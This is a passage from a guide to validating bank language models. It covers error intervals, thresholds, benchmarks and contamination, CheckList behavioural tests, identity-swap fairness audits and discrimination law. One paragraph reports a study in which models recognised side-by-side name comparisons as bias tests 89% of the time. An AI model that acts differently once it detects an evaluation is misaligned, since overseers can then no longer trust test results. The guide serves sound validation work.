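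The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable for small groups. If the model catches all 30 complaints from one group of customers, the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval starts at about 89%. Small groups also leave a lot of uncertainty whichever formula the validator uses. If the model catches 24 of 30 complaints written in broken English, recall for that group is 80%, with an interval from about 63% to 90%. An interval this wide is a reason to collect more such messages before deciding whether the model treats these customers worse.

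Checking all the flagged messages but only 1,000 of the 9,432 unflagged ones reduces labelling but gives only a rough estimate of recall. Missed complaints are so rare among unflagged messages that the validator would expect to find about three in the 1,000. Finding three is consistent with about 10 to 83 missed complaints in the whole sample, so recall could be anywhere from 82% to 97%.

None of these intervals allows for wrong labels. Suppose the labellers overlooked 96 politely worded complaints among the 9,600 "other" messages, an error rate of 1%, and the model flagged half of them. The true number of complaints is then 496, of which the model caught 416. Recall falls from 92% to 84%, well below the interval, while precision rises from 65% to 73% because 48 of the supposed false alarms were real complaints. A validator who read all 200 false alarms would find those 48 and could infer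 from such a high number that the labellers had probably overlooked others.

### How error costs set the threshold

These results are for a threshold of 20%, after correcting the scores for the extra complaints in the training data. By the rule in the design review, 20% is the right threshold if a missed complaint is four times as serious as a false alarm, and about 5% if it is 20 times as serious. The table shows the results of different thresholds on the 10,000 test messages, with each false alarm given a weight of 1 and each missed complaint a weight of either 4 or 20.

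| Threshold | Missed complaints | False alarms | Cost at 4 to 1 | Cost at 20 to 1 | Flagged messages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 380 | 1,660 | 38,000 |
| 20% | 32 | 200 | 328 | 840 | 56,800 |
| 5% | 16 | 440 | 504 | 760 | 82,400 |
| 2% | 9 | 680 | 716 | 860 | 107,100 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% catches 16 more complaints and adds 240 false alarms, or 15 for each extra complaint. That is worthwhile if missing a complaint is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only 4 times as bad. Lowering the threshold further to 2% adds about 34 false alarms for each extra complaint and would flag more than the 100,000 messages staff can read in a year.

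The ratio is a judgement about harm to customers, so the head of complaints, rather than the developers, should set it. Asking for the ratio directly may not get a useful answer, and it is easier to ask how many routine messages staff should be willing to read to find one more complaint.

If the bank moves the threshold to 5% because of this table, it should confirm the new recall of 96% on fresh messages. Luck probably played only a small part in that figure, since there were only four thresholds to choose from.

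### Comparison with a challenger model

"Benchmarking" can mean comparing a model with another one on the bank's own data or scoring it on a public test set. Supervisors use the term in the first sense, as in the earlier comparison between the encoder and the word-count regression.

The second model is called a challenger. Suppose the bank fine-tunes RoBERTa on the same training messages and sets its threshold so that it flags 568 of the test messages, as the detector does. It catches 352 of the 400 complaints, a recall of 88%, compared with 92% for the detector. The challenger's Wilson interval, 84.4% to 90.8%, overlaps with the detector's, which might suggest that the difference is due to chance.

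This overlap is misleading because both models scored the same messages. The validator should set aside the 342 complaints that both models caught and the 22 that both missed, since these can't show which model is better. Of the other 36, the detector alone caught 26 and the challenger alone caught 10. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The detector therefore probably catches more complaints than the challenger, by roughly 1,600 a year. The validator should also read all 36 messages to learn what kinds of complaint each model misses.

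Comparing a model with a challenger is fair only if the bank puts similar effort into both. If developers spend six months on their own model and an afternoon on the challenger, their own model will usually score higher, so it is better for the validator to build the challenger, or at least to choose its settings. The comparison should also include the bank's existing process, because a new model that scores slightly below the challenger may still catch far more complaints than the keyword list staff use today.

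### Public benchmarks for financial text

A public benchmark is a published test set with a scoring rule. The closest one to the complaint detector is BANKING77. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced it as a set of 13,083 customer-service queries, each labelled with one of 77 intents. An intent is what the customer wants, such as information about an exchange rate. In *RuleChef* (2026), a prompted generative model scored over 98%, but on only 200 queries covering 25 of the intents. A score of 98% on 200 queries has a confidence interval of about 95% to 99%, and 25 intents are easier to tell apart than 77. Earlier models that had seen ten examples of each intent reached 86–87% on all 77.

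Some of the labels in BANKING77 look wrong. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two automated methods to search its 10,003 training queries. One flagged labels that conflicted with a trained classifier's predictions, and the other flagged pairs of queries that had different labels but a cosine similarity above 0.85. Together they flagged over 1,400 queries, or 14%. One query about how many days a new card takes had the label for a contactless payment fault. Other cases are less clear. The benchmark has separate intents for a card's arrival and its estimated delivery, and a question about when a new card will come could belong to either.

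When Ying and Thomas removed the flagged queries, their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. This rise is weaker evidence of labelling errors than it seems, because removing queries that confuse one classifier will also raise the score of a similar classifier, even if the labels were right. The researchers did not check the flagged queries by hand, and when Northcutt and colleagues had people check labels that a similar method had flagged in other datasets, only 51% were wrong. Still, if even a few per cent of the labels are wrong, a one-point difference between two vendors' scores is little reason to prefer either model.

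Financial PhraseBank tests whether a model can label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. This resembles adverse-news screening, but a report of falling profits is negative without suggesting a crime, and a sentence mentioning that a director is on trial may be neutral.

Financial PhraseBank is also part of *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 36 datasets covering 24 tasks, from finding company names in contracts to credit scoring and stock trading. The Financial PhraseBank portion has 970 test sentences. Some of the datasets only roughly resemble real work. One summarisation test, for example, uses the headlines of 2,000 news articles as the correct summaries, but a bank's call summaries need to contain much more than a headline. A vendor that quotes a FinBen score should say which dataset it comes from.

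Three older benchmarks test calculations based on company reports. FinQA asks questions that need several steps of arithmetic, ConvFinQA puts such questions into a conversation, and TAT-QA combines tables with text. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on all three. The best scores it lists are 82.7% on FinQA, 91.9% on ConvFinQA and 95.9% on TAT-QA.

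FinanceBench contains 10,231 questions about the public filings of US companies. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, who introduced it in *FINANCEBENCH*, intended the questions to be clear-cut and to serve as a minimum performance standard. Only 150 are public, as *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) notes, and most published scores use those. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found nine of them unusable because the source documents were broken or missing. Of the other 141 questions, 53 ask for a single figure, and only two ask for the main reasons behind a change. A good score is therefore mostly evidence that a system can find and calculate figures.

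FinanceBench scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini tools to search a collection of filings, look for terms within a document and open the relevant part. It answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly, compared with 94% when the researchers gave it the right pages. They list a score of only 24% for a conventional system that searches once and then answers. That comparison may not be exact, because the reported 24.24% is not a whole number of questions out of 150. But the gap is large enough that a bank should ask which search system produced a vendor's score and whether the product it would buy includes the same one.

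| Benchmark | Closest use in a bank | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | Sorting customer messages | Whether the model recognises a complaint, especially in a long email |
| Financial PhraseBank | Screening news | Whether the model recognises reports of crime and links them to the right person |
| FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA | Calculations from company accounts | Whether the model copies terms correctly from loan contracts |
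| FinanceBench | Questions about long documents | Whether the bank's own search system finds the right page |

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, or something very close to them. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark's questions and can work out 80% of the rest. It will score 86%, but a bank that gives it new questions should expect 80%. This can happen without the supplier cheating, because public test sets get copied across the web, where suppliers collect enormous quantities of training text. Stanishevskii and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions in their new benchmark may overlap with models' training data.

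Benchmark designers have tried to prevent this. The experts who wrote the 537 questions in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) focused on documents from 2024 or later, which most models of the time could not have seen in training. This protection weakens as suppliers train new models on more recent text. Keeping questions private gives longer protection, so a vendor's score on the unpublished part of FinanceBench would be more convincing than one on the 150 public questions.

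A validator can test for contamination by changing the figures in a filing and asking the model the same question again. A model that gives the original answer has probably memorised it. The bank's own test messages need protection too. If developers paste them into a prompt while refining it, or a supplier keeps them for training, the bank can no longer use them as held-out data.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, when so many models score near the top that the results no longer separate them. On TAT-QA, Stanishevskii and colleagues report 94.24% for GPT-5.4 and 94.18% for Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model. On a test set of 1,668 questions, the difference is one question. The two models could still differ greatly on a bank's own documents.

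### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found at least one weakness in nearly every paper. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

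These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their average agreement was 0.52 on a measure related to Cohen's kappa, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The finding about statistical tests matters most to a bank because it means that published rankings seldom include the kind of interval that the complaint detector needed.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings from two reasoning benchmarks were often no more alike than those from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, although they should be if "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities. In one analysis, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared topic did.

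The most useful example for banks is BBQ, a test of social bias. For example, a model is told only that two people go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that suppliers publish with a new commercial model, so a bank that accepts it as evidence of fair treatment may be relying on a measure of reasoning.

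Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability. Strong models may be better at everything, which could make rankings similar even if each benchmark measures something different. The results therefore do not prove that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure the same thing. But they suggest that a bank may learn little more from a vendor's separate scores for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension than how strong the model is in general.

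### When a public score is useful

Public scores are most useful for shortening a list of vendors. A bank that wants a tool to read company accounts might find twelve products, and it can't put all of them through security checks and tests on its own documents. If one vendor reports 75% on TAT-QA, the bank can reasonably drop it unless the vendor has a good explanation. Stanishevskii and colleagues report 92% on that benchmark for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Specialising in finance doesn't guarantee a higher score, since the finance model Fin-R1 scored 91%. If two products score 94% and 95%, the bank should choose between them on other grounds.

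Before relying on a benchmark score, the bank should ask for the test date, the model version, the number of questions and a description of any search tools or special prompts used. A score for a different version or configuration may be a poor guide to how the product on sale performs.

A public benchmark score is not evidence that a model is fit for the bank's purpose. The acceptance criteria for the complaint detector concern missed complaints and the number of messages staff must read, and nobody can calculate either from a BANKING77 score. The customers, the definition of a complaint and the share of complaints in the inbox are different. Even a perfect score would not show that the model can detect complaints, because BANKING77 has no label for whether the customer is complaining.

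A bank can check whether a benchmark is worth using for screening by testing five or six products on its own messages and comparing the resulting ranking with the benchmark's. If the two rankings are similar, the benchmark is a reasonable filter for the next purchase of the same kind. If they differ widely, the bank may have been rejecting good products because of their benchmark scores.

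## Writing behavioural tests for a banking text model

The complaint detector's 92% recall on held-out messages does not show which kinds of complaint it misses. The sample contained 400 complaints, and some kinds, such as a sarcastic message from a customer locked out of an account, may have appeared once or never. To look for such weaknesses directly with a behavioural test, the validator writes or edits a set of messages that probe one ability, decides beforehand what the model should do with them, and counts how often it does something else.

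### The CheckList method

Much of this practice comes from CheckList, a method and free software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without reading its code. The method therefore works even on a vendor's model whose weights and training data are secret.

The tester fills in a grid with a row for each ability and a column for each type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten abilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, working out whom "he" or "she" refers to, working out who did what to whom, and logical consistency. Some cells stay empty because not every type of test suits every ability.

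A minimum functionality test consists of simple cases, each with a known correct answer. For example, a sentiment model must classify "I didn't love the food" as negative. Because the cases are simple, a failure is hard to excuse, and it often shows that the model relies on a shortcut, such as treating the word "love" as a sign of positive sentiment.

In an invariance test, the tester might replace one city with another in a tweet to an airline, and the model's predicted sentiment should stay the same. A directional test uses a change that should move the output in a known direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive.

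Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they compare two outputs with each other. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) relates this to metamorphic testing, a software technique for programs whose correct output is not known in advance. However, a model can pass these tests while being wrong on both inputs. If the complaint detector misses both "I'm disappointed with the fee" and a misspelled version of it, it still passes the spelling invariance test. The validator should therefore also report how many of the original complaints the model flagged.

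The tester must also decide how much change counts as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. That rule is too lenient for the complaint detector, which flags messages scoring above 20%. If a typo lowers a complaint's score from 24% to 16%, no trained reader will see the complaint, but the rule would not count this as a failure because the score moved by only 0.08. The bank should count every lost flag as a failure and report large score changes separately.

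### Failure rates in 2019 models

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment products in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases each model failed in six of the tests.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with a clearly positive or negative adjective | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
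| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| One person's name replaced with another | Invariance | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| A negative phrase added | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

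BERT's results on negation are the most useful for a validator. It correctly classified 92.7% of held-out film reviews and 91.5% of those that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of the sentences with the negation at the end. Most reviews with a "not" in them probably contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion, so a model can classify them correctly without handling the "not".

These products and models are out of date, so the figures should not be used to judge what the same companies sell today. A current generative model would probably pass almost all of these tests. Recent studies of generative models, described below, test instead whether an irrelevant detail such as a name or writing style changes a decision, and their results differ. But the bank's complaint detector is itself a fine-tuned BERT-type encoder, so a validator has good reason to run the negation tests on it.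 *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists adaptations of CheckList for hate speech, clinical text and a dozen languages.

### Does the method help testers?

In one of their two studies of people using CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment product in the table. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and its own sets of difficult cases, and had fixed many faults that customers reported. It came up with about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many faults it had not known about. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the study had no comparison group and the researchers, one of whom worked at Microsoft, helped build the tests.

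The other study was a controlled experiment in which eighteen people with experience of language models, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without guidance, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the software for writing templates. The table shows the average per person.

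| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of abilities accounts for most of the gain. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but raised the number of faults found by less than one per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, although a separate rater reached nearly the same totals. They wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the experiment provides no evidence on the other two types. For a bank with little time, a good list of what the model must be able to do is probably more useful than software that produces thousands of cases.

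### A test suite for the complaint detector

Every expected result needs a reason, and for a bank the reason should come from its own rules. Suppose the hypothetical bank's complaints policy contains these five:

- **Rule 1.** Any expression of dissatisfaction with the bank is a complaint, however the customer words it and whoever is at fault.
- **Rule 2.** This applies to every retail product, any sum of money and any date.
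- **Rule 3.** A message about a closed complaint is not a new complaint unless the customer is still dissatisfied.
- **Rule 4.** A request for information is not a complaint, even if it concerns the complaints procedure.
- **Rule 5.** Spelling, grammar and language make no difference.

In the table, each sample stands for a set of perhaps 50 to 500 similar cases.

| Ability | Test type | Sample input | Expected result | Reason |
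|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Minimum functionality | "I'm not happy with the new overdraft fee." | Flag | Rule 1: the customer is dissatisfied |
| Negation | Minimum functionality | "I have no problem with the new fee. When does it start?" | No flag | Rule 4: the customer only wants a date |
| Polite complaint | Minimum functionality | "I don't like to make a fuss, but I had hoped for a reply by now." | Flag | Rule 1: tone is irrelevant |
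| Sarcasm | Minimum functionality | "Locked out again. Brilliant service, as always." | Flag | Rule 1: the praise is not sincere |
| Resolved complaint | Minimum functionality | "Thanks for dealing with my complaint. I'm happy with the refund." | No flag | Rule 3: no dissatisfaction remains |
| Partly resolved complaint | Directional | Add "But it should never have taken two months" to the message above | Score rises above the threshold | Rule 3: the customer is still dissatisfied |
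| Repeated contact | Directional | Add "This is the third time I've asked" to "When will my card arrive?" | Score rises | Rule 1: the addition implies dissatisfaction |
| Spelling | Invariance | "I'm very disappointed" becomes "Im vrey dissapointed" | Same flag | Rule 5 |
| Product names | Invariance | "My Everyday Saver is still frozen" becomes "My Gold Card is still frozen" | Same flag | Rule 2: all retail products count |
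| Amounts | Invariance | "You took $15 I never agreed to" becomes "You took $1,500 I never agreed to" | Same flag | Rule 2: there is no minimum loss |
| Dates | Invariance | "Your branch lost my form on 3 March" becomes "on 9 March" | Same flag | Rule 2: the date is irrelevant |
| Mixed languages | Minimum functionality | "Hi, you charged me twice y nadie me contesta" (Spanish for "and nobody answers me") | Flag | Rule 5 |
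| Mention of a complaint | Minimum functionality | "Does making a complaint affect my credit score?" | No flag | Rule 4: the customer wants information |
| Long message | Invariance | Put 600 words of routine questions before a complaint | Same flag | Rule 1: position is irrelevant |

Writing the suite can reveal that the rules are unclear. For example, the detector's permitted use covers English-language messages, but nobody may have decided whether a message that is half Spanish qualifies. The head of complaints has to decide, and the validator should record that decision next to the test instead of treating the model's answer as correct.

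Test messages that the model must not flag are as important as those it must flag. A model that reacts to the word "complaint" would pass many of the tests for real complaints, but it would also flag messages that use the word while thanking the bank for a refund or asking about credit scores.

### Deriving tests from policy, incidents and known errors

A list of grammatical abilities would miss some of these rows. "Thanks for dealing with my complaint" is easy to parse, and it is difficult only because the bank's policy treats it differently from an open complaint. One way to cover a policy is to go through it sentence by sentence and write at least one case that falls just inside each rule and one just outside it.

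Banks can also draw tests from vendors' documents. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) separates developers' published safety claims into those that a tester can check by prompting the model and those that can't be checked that way, then turns the first group into tests. A bank can test a vendor's promise that a product recognises complaints about every kind of account, but it can't use behavioural tests to check a promise that the training data contained no personal details.

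The bank's incident records show which mistakes have already harmed customers. Suppose that last year staff overlooked 14 complaints from debt advisers acting for customers. The validator can shorten one of them to a sentence such as "I am writing for Mr Lee, who has had no reply since May", and then vary the writer's role, the problem and the product. The suite should also include some of the original messages, once the bank has removed personal details, because real letters from advisers tend to be longer and more formal than invented ones.

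The validator can find known errors in the results of the performance tests. Suppose the validator reads the 32 complaints that the detector missed and finds that nine describe a problem without any word of displeasure, as in "The transfer I made on Monday hasn't arrived and my rent is due tomorrow". The validator should write 50 or so new messages of this kind rather than reuse the nine, because developers will probably add those nine to the training data, and a retrained model might then recognise them without having learned the general pattern. The validator should also write new messages similar to those that caused false alarms.

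People who know the product think of abilities to test that no general list contains. The Microsoft team added a test for opinions that depend on an unstated expectation, such as "There was no AC" (air conditioning). Bank customers write the same way when they report that a branch had no working cash machine.

*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) argues that a bank or other business should build a durable evaluation instead of improvising one at the end of a project. For a test suite, that means storing each test with its reason, its author and the version of the policy it follows. When the bank changes Rule 3, the validator can find every test whose expected answer has to change.

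### Templates, edited messages and hand-written cases

A template is a sentence with blanks and a list of words for each blank. With 12 ways to express displeasure, 10 subjects and 15 products, the template "I'm {not happy} with the {delay} on my {mortgage}" produces 1,800 messages. CheckList can also suggest words for a blank by using RoBERTa to fill it in, and the tester then removes the unsuitable ones.

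Templates give the tester full control. If the detector handles "not happy" but fails on "can't say I'm pleased", the tester will see it in the results. But all 1,800 messages have the same structure. In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) add that templates take time and expert knowledge, depend on the writer's imagination, and can produce text unlike the data the model will receive. Three of the four researchers worked in model risk management at the US bank Wells Fargo. To address these problems, the team had a language model write the cases.

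Perturbation means editing existing messages, usually with software. The edited messages keep the length, digressions and poor punctuation of real ones, and the bank can use thousands of unlabelled messages for invariance tests. Software can easily add typos, but changing an amount is harder because a message may contain the same sum twice, or a total that no longer adds up after the edit.

Hand-written cases are best for sarcasm, politeness and anything else that depends on how people talk to their bank. Experienced complaints staff can write them, but the work is slow, and people who know the expected answer tend to write examples that are too clear. A second member of staff should label the cases without seeing the expected results. If a label differs from the expected result, the case is probably unsuitable for a minimum functionality test, which is supposed to contain only easy cases.

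A bank could sensibly test the complaint detector with templates for negation and product names; edits for spelling, amounts and dates; and hand-written messages for the rest.

### Testing for unequal treatment

An identity swap is an invariance test in which the validator changes only a sign of who the customer is. The simplest version replaces the name in the signature. The validator can also rewrite the message in a dialect, or add a reference to a disability, such as "I use a wheelchair", to a complaint about a fee. The complaint is the same, so the detector should give the same result.

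Like the transplant test for shortcuts, an identity swap needs a control. Suppose the validator takes 1,000 real complaints and signs each with a name common in group A. As a control, the validator replaces each name with another from group A, which changes the flag on 14 messages; seven lose it and seven gain it. Using a name common in group B instead changes the flag on 25 messages; 19 lose it and six gain it. If the group made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 6 would occur only about 1.5% of the time. For every 10,000 complaints from group B, the model would miss about 130 more than if the same customers had names from group A.

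The number of changed results alone would have been misleading, because a model that changes 25 flags, about half in each direction, does not disadvantage either group, although its instability is still a fault. The validator should use many names for each group, since any single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in lending, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications, made six versions of each by combining two races with three credit scores, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. With everything else identical, the model recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The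 approval gap was about as large as the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points.

Few banks would include an applicant's race in a prompt, so the researchers also tested indirect signs of it. Names commonly associated with Black Americans lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised rates by 0.10 points. Changing the applicant's city from the one with the fewest Black residents in a state to the one with the most raised rates by 0.06 points, with no clear effect on approvals. Applicants aged 70 also fared worse than those aged 30, but the researchers found no significant difference between men and women. When the prompt stated race, all eight models tested recommended higher rates for Black applicants. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures describe only that generation.

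Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed the neighbourhood instead of the applicant. They built 8,373 pairs from real applications that lenders had refused. One version in each pair kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and the other used a mostly white neighbourhood with similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small open models refused the version with the original neighbourhood significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

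The fourth model, from the French company Mistral, made nearly identical decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the application from the minority neighbourhood. A bank that compared only approvals would miss this difference. The reasons matter because applicants can learn from them what to fix before applying again. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, which is a stronger signal than an address, so the gaps may be larger than a bank would see in practice.

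Five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, did much better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which varied only the names on job applications, credit files and emergency medical cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. A candidate's position in a list affected its ranking at least as much as any demographic difference the study measured. However, the study used only 12 credit files, and its lending test could not rule out a small penalty in rankings.

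Vohra and Ravikiran also planted differences of known size in some of their data to check that the method would detect them. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. A bank should run the same check before it accepts a finding of no difference, for example by lowering the scores of 3% of the messages signed with group B names and seeing whether the test detects the change.

Generative models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked the applications equally, as they did when only a hobby differed. These side-by-side comparisons therefore reveal little about a prompted model. The complaint detector scores each message separately, so it cannot compare similar ones.

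Two studies are closer to the running example. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles that varied by the writer's age, region, education and social class. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Writing that sounded older, better educated or wealthier received slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. But the systems reached different decisions about awarding money on two versions of the same complaint 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

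*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that grade call-centre staff from transcripts. The details it changed included the agent's name, religious expressions, references to disability and past performance scores. On average, between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no judgments changed, depending on the model. These rates include changes in both directions, so they measure inconsistency but not which groups it disadvantages.

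Telling a model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. In the experiment by Bowen and colleagues, an instruction to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions, and some widened the gaps. A bank that adds such an instruction has changed the model and needs to repeat the swaps.

### What discrimination law makes a bank test

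In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating people worse because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. Identity swaps test for this kind of discrimination, called disparate treatment. The validator can use the list to decide which swaps to include, though it omits disability, which other US laws cover.

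NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that disparate impact arises when a practice that is neutral on its face harms a protected group. For example, a detector that misses badly spelled complaints treats everyone by the same rule, but it may miss more of the complaints from customers who grew up speaking another language. Swapping names would not reveal this, so the validator has to compare recall between groups of real customers.

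The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, has dropped the requirement to look for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its amended rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the bureau has held that the Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree. The rule also doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Identity swaps therefore remain necessary for any US lending model, and a bank would be unwise to stop comparing groups.

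EU law requires both kinds of test. Its directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination based on race, ethnic origin and sex in services offered to the public. Indirect discrimination closely resembles disparate impact. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, extends protection in consumer lending to further grounds, including age, disability and language. A European bank should therefore add language to its list of swaps.

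These lending laws apply less clearly to a complaint detector. A complaint about a loan is arguably part of a credit transaction, while one about a savings account is not. The bank can't easily run separate tests for the two, and testing every message takes little effort.

### Faults in the tests themselves

An edit can change the correct answer. Removing "still" from "I am still waiting for my card" may turn a complaint into a progress report, and a detector that then stops flagging the message would be correct even though the test counts it as a failure. Priest instructed the language models to preserve every fact when they rewrote the complaints. Two other models then checked a sample, and one found material changes of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites, the other in 11.7%. Some decisions changed even when neither checker had found a fault, so altered facts did not explain all the instability,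 but the disagreement between the checkers shows that such screening is uncertain. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also used a language model to check that each altered transcript kept its meaning, and discarded those that failed.

Even CheckList contains doubtful test cases. In one directional test, the software added praise such as "You are brilliant" to tweets addressed to airlines, and a model failed if its sentiment score fell by more than 0.1. After an angry tweet about a cancelled flight, that sentence reads as sarcasm, so a lower score would be correct.

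Other tests use sentences that no customer would write. CheckList's negation tests include "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff." All three commercial products failed at least 98% of these negation tests. This is a real weakness, but developers who spend a month fixing it may help very few customers. Before asking for a fix, the validator should search the bank's messages for the same construction.

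The most serious mistake is to require invariance when a change in the message can legitimately change the output. Changing "3 March" to "9 March" in a message about a lost form should have no effect. But "I applied yesterday and haven't heard back" is an enquiry, while "I applied six weeks ago and haven't heard back" is probably a complaint. Adding "I'm blind" to a message about a fee should also have no effect, but in a message about letters that the bank sends only in small print, it explains why the customer is complaining.

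Name swaps can go wrong in the same way. In adverse-news screening, the model has to match the name, so a different name should often produce a different result. In a less obvious case, *MortarBench* (2026) inserted deposits into a mortgage applicant's bank statement and asked models which ones could be of foreign origin. The models picked deposits from people or companies with English names in 15.7% of cases. In a related test, translating invented company names into other languages raised the rate by about 65 percentage points on average. A company's name in Polish is weak evidence that a payment came from abroad, so it could justify a small difference, but not one of 65 points. A person's name is even weaker evidence, since many people with Polish names bank in the US.

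Style can also be relevant to the grade. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues treat the strength of an agent's sympathy as irrelevant, and compare "I see" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". But one of their sample questions for grading calls is whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, and a human grader might reasonably answer it differently for the two replies.

The validator can catch many of these faults by having two complaints handlers label a sample of the edited messages without seeing the originals or the model's scores. Suppose an edit changes the detector's output on 60 of 1,000 messages. The handlers read all 60 and find that the edit changed the correct answer in 35, which leaves 25 real failures, or 2.5% instead of 6%. They should also read some of the 940 messages on which the output stayed the same, because the detector may have missed an edit that should have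 changed its output.

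## Generating test cases with a language model

Writing behavioural tests by hand is slow. *AutoTestForge* cites an estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates, which cover only one or two abilities. A language model can write hundreds of cases in that time. In their Wells Fargo study, Li and colleagues propose generating tests this way for model validation. They argue that behavioural tests can help evaluate conceptual soundness because the tests examine how a model handles both language and its subject matter.

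### From customer reviews to test cases

Li and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books, music, videos, toys and mobile apps, not bank messages. They labelled reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and dropped those with three. They trained four classifiers on 32,847 reviews written up to April 2014 and tested them on 7,030 from 2015.

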